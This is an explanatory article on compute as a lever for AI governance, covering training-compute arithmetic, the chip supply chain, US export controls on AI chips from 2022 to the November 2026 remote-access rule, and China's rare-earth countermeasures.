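# Compute as a governance lever: AI chips, export controls, electricity and shortages

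## What is compute, and why can governments act on it?

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and the hardware that supplies it. The most capable systems need tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that draw as much electricity as a city. A handful of companies make the chips, and the electricity comes over grids that governments already regulate. This gives governments ways to influence compute, and they have begun to use them. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the leading AI chips to Chinese organisations. The United States and the European Union have also subsidised chip factories, and in 2023 the White House ordered developers to report their largest training runs. These measures have different purposes, but debates about compute often fail to distinguish between them.

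### Chips, operations and speed

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the mathematical models behind nearly all current AI. This arithmetic is mostly multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and an AI chip does many of these operations at once. To compare stocks of different chips, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

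FLOP (floating-point operations) measures the size of a computing job, such as a training run, by the number of additions and multiplications it takes. FLOP/s measures how many of these operations a chip or cluster does each second. An H100 can reach about 990 trillion FLOP/s (9.9 × 10¹⁴) on the 16-bit numbers common in training. (NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion, but for a mode in which the chip skips zeros.) No chip sustains its top speed for months, because it has to wait for data and for other chips. The share of its top speed that a chip delivers in practice is called its utilisation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes 40% utilisation in large training runs.

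In training, software processes vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request or carry out a task. A training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but a popular model gives billions of answers. Estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, suggest that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and development (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Research and development includes many experiments besides the final training run. Epoch AI's figures for a model's "training compute" count only the final run, so they understate the compute used to develop the model.

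### Why compute, when AI has other inputs?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), written by nineteen researchers, five of them then at OpenAI, makes the standard argument. It argues that compute largely determines what the most advanced AI can do, and that governments can act on compute more easily than on any other input to AI.

Sastry and colleagues support the first claim with scaling laws, the finding that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and model size. Developers have acted on this finding. Since 2010, the compute used to train notable models has doubled about every six months, much faster than chips have become cheaper, so most of the growth came from spending more on chips. But scaling laws predict average error and do not reliably predict particular abilities, some of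 which appear suddenly. The amount of compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and Sastry and colleagues treat it that way.

For the second claim they compare compute with data, algorithms, skilled people and the trained model itself. The ratings below are their own judgements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How easily can outsiders detect it? | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
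| How easily can someone withhold it? | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| How easily can someone count it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| How concentrated is the supply? | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Anyone can copy a published algorithm, a dataset or a file of model weights at almost no cost, and the original owner cannot take the copy back. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. While one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use it, and whoever holds it can shut a user out by disconnecting the network cable. Officials can count chips and read their speed off a data sheet, but they cannot measure a research team's talent this way. Chips also come from very few suppliers.

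Most product law deals with harmful use, but Sastry and colleagues argue that AI also needs rules on training, since neither kind of rule would suffice alone. Use is hard to police once a model has spread. A single copy runs on few chips, and thieves can steal weights that the developer never meant to release. Some harms also don't depend on how much a model is used; helping someone design a pathogen once is enough. During training, by contrast, a dangerous model is still in one place and needs a great deal of hardware.

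### How visible is a large training run?

Arithmetic can test part of this. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (Developers now publish little about their runs, so larger ones may have escaped the list.) Suppose that a developer did the same run on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation:

- Speed: 100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
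- Time: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.96 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days.

Colossus, the Memphis cluster where xAI actually trained Grok 4, is a guide to how much power is needed. Pilz and colleagues estimate that its 200,000 chips required about 300 megawatts (MW), or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The chip itself uses at most 0.7 kilowatts of that, and servers, networking and cooling use the rest. The 100,000 chips in the example would draw about 150 MW for nearly five months, as much as about 125,000 American households.

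This estimate is accurate to within a factor of two at best. Epoch AI estimates that the real run took 246 million H100-hours, or about 102 days on 100,000 chips, but warns that it had to rely on vague public statements from xAI. The two estimates would match if the chips reached 57% utilisation, or if part of the work used faster, less precise arithmetic. Either way, someone has to keep a very large site running for months, which Epoch AI estimates would cost $490 million.

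Using fewer chips for longer does little to hide such a run. With a tenth of the chips, power demand would fall to 15 MW, but the run would take four years, and competitors would have moved ahead long before it finished. More efficient chips would do more to hide it. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing per watt of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.34 each year between 2019 and 2025. After three more years at that pace, a developer could repeat the run in the same 146 days on about 62 MW.

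So the electricity company, the planning authority and anyone with satellite images can probably find the site. Learning what happens inside is much harder. When Pilz and colleagues searched public sources for AI supercomputers, they found only 10–20% of the capacity they believe exists, though they found about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. Outside estimates of a company's total compute are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its central estimate for OpenAI is 1.7 million, and 100,000 H100s would be about 6% of that, so outsiders could miss a training run the size of Grok 4's among OpenAI's ordinary work. Knowing who owns a site may not reveal who uses it either, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware.

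The data centre's operator knows far more. It bills customers by the chip-hour and can often tell training from inference by network traffic, since an inference cluster exchanges data with users all day while a training cluster reads mostly from local storage. A government that wants to know who is training which models has to get the information from operators and developers, by law or by agreement.

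### Three uses, and their limits

Sastry and colleagues call this use of compute "visibility". Their main example is Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, which required US developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The run in the example would have been five times that threshold.

Allocation means changing who gets compute. The National AI Research Resource in the United States, for instance, is meant to give academics and others outside the big companies compute they could not otherwise afford. Export controls also change allocation, by reducing a chosen country's access to compute.

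Enforcement means using the hardware to make people follow rules. In one proposal, each chip would carry a digital licence that a regulator has to renew, and the chip would slow down or stop if the licence expired. Sastry and colleagues describe such mechanisms as highly speculative and warn that a switch that lets a regulator disable a data centre might let a hacker do it too. They also disagree among themselves about which of the measures in their paper, if any, would be desirable.

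They also concede that better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability every year. They answer that the most capable models will still need the most compute, so governments can still reach the few companies at the frontier. That argument holds if the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else, but not if it lies at a fixed level of capability, which developers will eventually reach with cheaper hardware. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects any costly capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. He adds that many compute thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to further training after the main run. He would rather regulate the company than the model.

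Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Under the assumptions in the example above, 100 H100s would finish a run of that size in 29 days and draw 150 kilowatts, too little for a grid operator to notice or a satellite to detect. Changing an existing model can take even less compute. Researchers used $200 and one chip to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights anyone could download. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute rules cannot reliably reach cases like these.

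Buyers can also evade controls by smuggling chips, using larger numbers of weaker chips that the rules do not cover, or renting computing power abroad. They could put a data centre underground, at extra cost, or split one training run across several smaller sites. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues thought that splitting a run was mainly a future problem. A year later Pilz and colleagues expected companies to do it more often for commercial reasons. If trends continued, the leading system would need 9,000 MW by 2030, more than any existing industrial facility uses. If they are right, large training runs will become harder to spot even when nobody is trying to hide them.

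Even effective controls can do harm. Monitoring can expose private data, a government file on every large training run would be a target for spies, and officials or well-connected companies can abuse power over compute. Sastry and colleagues would limit controls to industrial-scale AI computing and leave consumer hardware alone. Such controls would cover only a small share of chips, since they estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

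### Shortages, rivals and safety

A developer that cannot get or freely use the chips it wants may be facing a shortage that nobody chose. Demand has exceeded what chip factories and power grids can supply. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets had to wait months or years for large orders. The shortage hurts buyers with the least money or the weakest contracts, including university researchers, and it ends when supply catches up.

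A state can use chip controls to hold back a rival. The US rules of 2022 restrict chips by destination, so they deny them to a Chinese laboratory with a harmless medical project but place no restraint on a careless developer in California. Success is measured by the gap between the two countries.

A safety rule governs what a developer does, whatever its nationality, and it binds the home country's own companies first. The 2023 reporting order was a mild example, since it required companies to report information but didn't prohibit any training. A safety rule succeeds if fewer dangerous systems are built, even if the country that adopts it loses some of its lead in AI.

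Real policies mix these purposes. The same 2023 order called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers who rented enough compute for a very large training run. Researchers had earlier proposed this check to close a gap in the export controls on China. Effects overlap as well. Sastry and colleagues discuss, without endorsing it, a yearly cap on the production of AI chips to give safety research time to catch up. For buyers, the cap would work just like a shortage, raising prices and most hurting those who already struggle to pay.

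## Which steps in making AI chips can be controlled?

Several companies, usually in different countries, work on an AI chip before it runs a model. A step is easiest to control when few companies can do it and newcomers would need years to catch up. A government also needs legal authority over those companies, and most of the important ones are outside the United States.

### From design to data centre

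Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI chips. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. At the end, the designer sends a factory files describing the chip's physical layout. A rich newcomer can hire help with this work. Epoch AI lists Broadcom as Google's long-standing partner, and Marvell and Alchip among Amazon's. Nvidia still dominates, with about half of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and over 66% of their total computing power, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

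Fabrication starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, typically 300 mm across. The factory coats it with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, etches the pattern into the surface and repeats this many times to build up transistors and wiring. The projection step, lithography, limits how small the transistors can be. Factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest patterns, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines, which can weigh 165 tons. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin mass production with EUV until around 2019. A competitor starting now would know that EUV works but would still have much to learn.

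TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. A new factory may cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build (Fortune, 2026). Manufacturers expand cautiously because they would bear the loss if demand fell. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips.

Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the processor: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They stack memory chips so that data can move in and out quickly. Memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). New production lines for HBM also take years. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's expansion, but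 Epoch AI still expects the shortage to last through 2027. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, links it to shortages in other industries.

Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that CoWoS has no current alternative at a comparable scale or yield (the share of units that work). But TSMC can expand packaging faster than anyone can build a chip factory. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024, and it eased during 2025. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, from the industry newsletter TechSoda, forecast that TSMC would reach 120,000–140,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026.

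A restriction on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging would fall almost entirely on AI. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest US designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. Phones, PCs and networking equipment took much of the rest, so a general limit on advanced fabrication would affect them too.

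Restrictions also differ in how soon they take effect. Every AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so cutting off any of these would reduce deliveries of finished chips once stocks ran out. Refusing to sell lithography machines works much more slowly, because a factory can keep using the machines it has as long as someone services them, and only its future growth is limited.

Server assembly is a poor place for a control because companies such as Foxconn and Quanta mount the chips in servers in several countries, and many others could do the same work. Assembly can also complicate record-keeping. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip companies book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be an assembler instead of the company that will run the chips. Installing the hardware and bringing it online can take further weeks or months, and much longer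 if the building or its power supply isn't ready.

### How can a US rule bind a Dutch or Taiwanese company?

A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Shenzhen never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rule lets US export controls reach it anyway. A product made abroad needs a licence from BIS, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, if it meets two conditions:

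- It comes directly from certain US technology or software, or from a factory or major piece of equipment that does.
- BIS has restricted that kind of product for that buyer or destination.

Summaries often leave out the second condition. The legal blog Law in Action, for instance, is too broad when it says the United States can assert jurisdiction if its technology appears anywhere in the supply chain. TSMC uses the same US equipment to make chips for European carmakers without needing a US licence for each delivery.

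Almost every advanced chip factory meets the first condition. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, supply tools that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix cannot easily replace, and chip designers depend on US software. In 2020 BIS used the rule against Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September, although Huawei had designed the chips in China and neither company is American. BIS extended the rule to advanced AI chips for all of China in October 2022, and to HBM in December 2024, including HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea.

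A foreign company that ignored the rule would risk fines, and BIS could bar US suppliers from selling to it. A chip factory would soon struggle without American spare parts and software. This threat works only while those suppliers are hard to replace, and each new use of the rule gives foreign manufacturers another reason to look for alternatives.

With ASML, Washington has relied more on persuasion. ASML builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, which gives the United States some legal authority over them, but the Dutch government controls exports of the finished machines. In 2019, after US lobbying, the Dutch government chose not to renew ASML's licence to ship one to China. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine there. When BIS extended the direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which have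 their own export controls.

| Step | Governments with direct authority | How US rules reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States; China (Huawei) | Directly, for US designers |
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands | US-made parts, but mainly Dutch cooperation |
| Fabrication | Taiwan, and the US for TSMC's Arizona plants | US tools and software |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea; United States (Micron) | US tools and software; directly for Micron |
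| Advanced packaging | Mainly Taiwan | US tools and software |
| Server assembly | Country where the plant stands | Licence rules follow the chip when someone re-exports it |
| Installation | Country where the data centre stands | The same, and directly for sites in the US |

The United States therefore has some control over every step except Huawei's own design work. But it often depends on other governments to inspect factories and investigate suspicious sales, since BIS cannot search a plant in Taiwan or South Korea on its own.

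### Who holds the chips already made?

Controls on production have little effect on chips that customers already have. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Of these, 15.7 million (78%) have a named owner, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers whom the data do not break down by company, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

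Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they appear to be H100-equivalents. Their figure for China is 5.5% of the total, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5%. The number of physical chips shipped is also about 20 million, so the two are easy to confuse.

Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, mostly in chips of its own design. A US rule on the use of existing chips could therefore cover most of the world's AI computing power by applying to these five companies, even where their chips are abroad.

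The figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are rough. They count chips delivered and ready for installation, do not explicitly account for retired ones, and have uncertainty ranges that typically span a factor of two. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had overstated the holdings of "other" owners by about a million H100-equivalents, which is a large change when estimating how much hardware a hidden project could have.

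Epoch AI has also published newer estimates. It now adds smuggled chips to China's holdings. Its median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would raise China's share of the 20.2 million from 5.5% to about 9%. That roughly agrees with customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which suggest that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. (These data track where chips are, whoever owns them.)

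The total is out of date as well. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock has grown at that rate, it reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter, equal to a tenth of the stock nine months earlier.

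At that pace, about half of all AI computing power is less than nine months old, so whoever controls chip production will control much of the computing power available in the near future. However, older chips remain useful for years. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Even if production stopped completely, as some treaty proposals envisage, current owners could still train large models for some time.

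### Can China build a supply chain of its own?

Lithography is the hardest step to copy. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's processors with older ASML machines that use longer-wavelength light. It gets finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and leaves more room for error. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even 2030 may be optimistic given how long ASML took to go from prototype to mass production, though China can follow ASML's example and has reportedly recruited former ASML engineers.

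Memory may limit China sooner. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before US controls closed the market. That stockpile will eventually run out, though China's leading memory maker, CXMT, is developing its own HBM. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, the computing power Huawei produces could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028.

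Forecasts for fabrication also favour the United States and its allies. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US industry's trade body, expects China to have only 2% of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nanometres by 2032, and the United States almost 30%. The projection depends on planned investments, which companies can cancel, and on slow Chinese progress.

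If the American plans succeed, chip production will be less concentrated in Taiwan, but it may remain just as concentrated in TSMC, which is building several of the new factories. The United States would gain direct authority over those factories. Taiwan would lose some of its importance, and China would remain vulnerable to any interruption in production there. Based on a model of such shocks, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

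### China's hold over rare earths

China controls other inputs that the chip industry needs, including rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, lasers and polishing materials. Chipmaking machines have rare-earth magnets in their precision motors, and coatings made from compounds of yttrium, a rare earth, protect the chambers where factories etch wafers. China mines more than half of the world's rare earths and refines about nine-tenths.

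China has tended to use this power in response to US measures. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States announced its HBM controls, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two other metals used in electronics, to the United States. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Officials issued licences slowly, and carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May.

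China soon obtained concessions. At talks in London in June it agreed to speed up licences, and the United States then lifted restrictions it had imposed in May on chip-design software. In July the US government told Nvidia it would again allow sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with earlier export rules. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked this decision to the agreement on magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for it, so rare earths may not fully explain the decision.

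On 9 October 2025 China announced a version of the American direct product rule. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the products' value, and officials would review sales for advanced chipmaking case by case. Ten days earlier, BIS had extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met on 30 October, both governments suspended these new rules for a year, and the United States cut one of its tariffs on Chinese goods from 20% to 10%. The licensing system China had introduced in April, the American controls on HBM and the Dutch ban on EUV sales all stayed in place.

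Rare earths are probably easier to replace than EUV machines, because other countries have deposits and the refining methods are well known. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and a factory with a few weeks' supply of magnets would run out long before then. China can therefore stop production quickly by withholding rare earths, whereas controls on chipmaking equipment mainly slow a rival's growth.

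China may soon have a second source of leverage in older, simpler chips, which are in nearly all electronic equipment. *Chained to China* (2025), a report to Congress by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, warns that a surge in Chinese production of these chips could drive other producers out of business. Europe saw the risk of relying on Chinese supply in autumn 2025, when the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and carmakers on several continents warned that they might have to stop production. China then allowed some exports to resume, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order.

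## How do US export controls on AI chips work?

An export control requires exporters to obtain a licence before sending certain products to certain places or buyers, or for certain uses. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of these products. AI chips are listed under the code 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. A chip falls under 3A090 only if it exceeds a published performance threshold. BIS also sorts countries into groups. Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

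BIS grants many of the licences that exporters request. It announces in advance whether it will presume approval, presume denial or decide case by case. Nvidia can normally ship its B200, a faster chip than the H100, to a German university without a licence. It needs a licence to ship one to an Egyptian university, but BIS presumes approval. BIS presumes denial for a Chinese university. It also presumes denial for a Chinese company's German subsidiary, because the rules also depend on where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

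BIS can also put a company on its Entity List, which restricts sales to that company, or tell a supplier in writing that a particular product now needs a licence. Other rules, called end-use controls, depend on what the buyer will do with the chips. They usually apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of a prohibited use, which in export law includes awareness that the use is highly probable. An exporter therefore cannot escape the rule by ignoring obvious signs.

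### Closing gaps, 2022 to 2024

The October 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which kept most of the arithmetic speed of its best chips but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. Slower connections hinder training, when thousands of chips constantly share results, but good engineers can partly work around them.

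In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and made total processing performance (TPP) the main measure. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The new rule covered every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800.

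A speed limit alone would have left another gap, since buyers could combine many smaller chips. BIS therefore added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), a chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is covered in the same way if its density is at least 5.92. If a designer cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the main threshold, but its density would still be about 19, so all four would need a licence. A designer could avoid the rule only by spreading the same circuits over more silicon, which costs more.

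BIS had also seen Chinese organisations obtain restricted products through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). BIS extended the licence requirement to about 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, and to companies anywhere whose ultimate parent is based in Macau or a country under an arms embargo. It would presume approval for most buyers in the newly added countries.

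In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of memory and chipmaking equipment to make it harder for China to produce its own AI chips. Earlier rules on chip hardware had focused on processors, so Chinese designers could still buy foreign memory (Mondaq, *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*). BIS also told exporters to presume that any chipmaking machine contains US-origin chips, so US rules can apply to almost every foreign-made machine sold to certain listed Chinese factories. It added 140 organisations to the Entity List as well (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*).

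### Two rules in January 2025

In 2024, processors that TSMC had made for another Chinese customer were found in Huawei's AI chips. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule for chip factories and packaging companies. They must now presume that any advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless BIS has approved the designer, the designer qualifies as "authorised", or a trusted company confirms that the finished chip has few enough transistors, usually fewer than 30 billion.

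The AI Diffusion Rule, published the same week, was much broader. It required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and small orders, and would have limited how many chips most other countries could import. JD Supra lists Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom among the favoured destinations. Some buyers there had to promise not to provide computing power to customers outside the group, even by renting it out. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

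Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days before, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It left the text in place, so for eighteen months the regulations contained a worldwide licence requirement that BIS applied only to countries on its older list and to companies whose parent companies were in arms-embargoed countries or Macau.

### From the H20 to the H200

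Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip for China, to fall just outside the 2023 rule's limits. The rule's second, lower band of control began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. But its memory supplies data faster than the H100's, which helps with inference because the processor often has to wait for memory.

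In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, and Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on chips and orders it could no longer use. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

President Trump went further in December 2025 and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much faster chip, if the government received 25%. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The H200 is below both limits, with the same TPP as the H100 (15,824)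 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, while the B200 exceeds both.

Exporters must also certify that there is enough supply for American buyers and that making chips for China will not reduce the factory capacity available for American orders. According to the Commerce Department, the recipient must have adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Exports of a product to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States.

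The change made sales possible, but in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, said that H200 exports to China had been "minimal".

### How Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

The 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, but it did not expressly say whether this included chips that a Malaysian company owned and a Chinese company used over the internet. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly to meet Chinese demand. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites research by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which estimates that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power by October 2026.

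The gap existed before the Diffusion Rule was withdrawn, because that rule never took effect, although Mint attributes the gap to the withdrawal. The withdrawal did lead some exporters to think that they could now sell chips to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement still covered these subsidiaries, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The guidance dealt with buying chips, and the question of renting them remained unsettled until November.

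### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, days after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling Chinese companies access to US chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, but the public can comment until mid-January 2027. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, a sign of disagreement within the government according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

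The main provision is a new section 744.24 of the export regulations. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The limit applies to a single data centre or to the combined total across "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a large cluster between two connected buildings. BIS will decide applications case by case.

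The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. Suppose a Malaysian company legally imported 2,000 H100s in 2024 for local customers and wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company in 2027. The chips stay in the same racks under the same owner. But BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", so the Malaysian company needs a licence. American companies that run data centres abroad need one too.

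### What 12 million TPP would allow

For the H100, the threshold works out as follows, again with 40% utilisation:

- Number of chips: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.
- Speed in practice: 758 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- Work in a year: 3.0 × 10¹⁷ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The table shows how long 758 H100s would take to repeat some well-known training runs. The sizes are Epoch AI's estimates, except for the legal threshold.

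| Training run | Approximate size (FLOP) | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 12 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China, 2024) | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |
| A run at the 2023 US reporting threshold | 10²⁶ | 11 years |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

A Chinese company that rented just under the limit could not train a frontier model on those chips alone, but it could adapt existing models, run small experiments or serve a moderate number of customers. It could even repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the model that surprised many American observers at the end of 2024, though it would need more computing power for the experiments that come before such a run.

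Total processing performance (TPP) measures speed, so the rule limits how much computing a customer can do at once, not in total. It also accounts for newer hardware, because fewer fast chips are needed to reach the threshold. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 333 of them would reach it. The law firm WilmerHale considers the threshold low. The Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence under its exception for small orders.

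But the limit may be less strict than it looks, because BIS has not clearly said how to add up the computing power that customers can access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether an operator must combine what it provides to separate restricted customers. If not, ten Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s from the same data centre. One company might also rent 700 from each of ten unconnected operators. Training a single model across those sites might make them "linked", because they would share a workload, but the company could run separate experiments or answer users' requests at each site without connecting them.

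In another way, the limit may be stricter than 758 chips. BIS now says the 2023 rule already required a licence to export chips to a data centre if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the centre's computing power. On that reading, a supplier would need a licence to equip a centre with 1,000 H100s if it knew that a Chinese company would rent 600 of them, even though 600 is below the new limit of 758.

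### What suppliers and data centres must check

A supplier has to find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. The supplier also has to tell the recipient that a later change to a prohibited use will require permission.

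The checks extend to the customer's own customers. A Singaporean software company might rent chips in Malaysia to train a model for a Chinese company or to provide a model to one. Both count as access for the Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Data centres may therefore have to rewrite their contracts to learn how customers use the chips, which some will regard as confidential.

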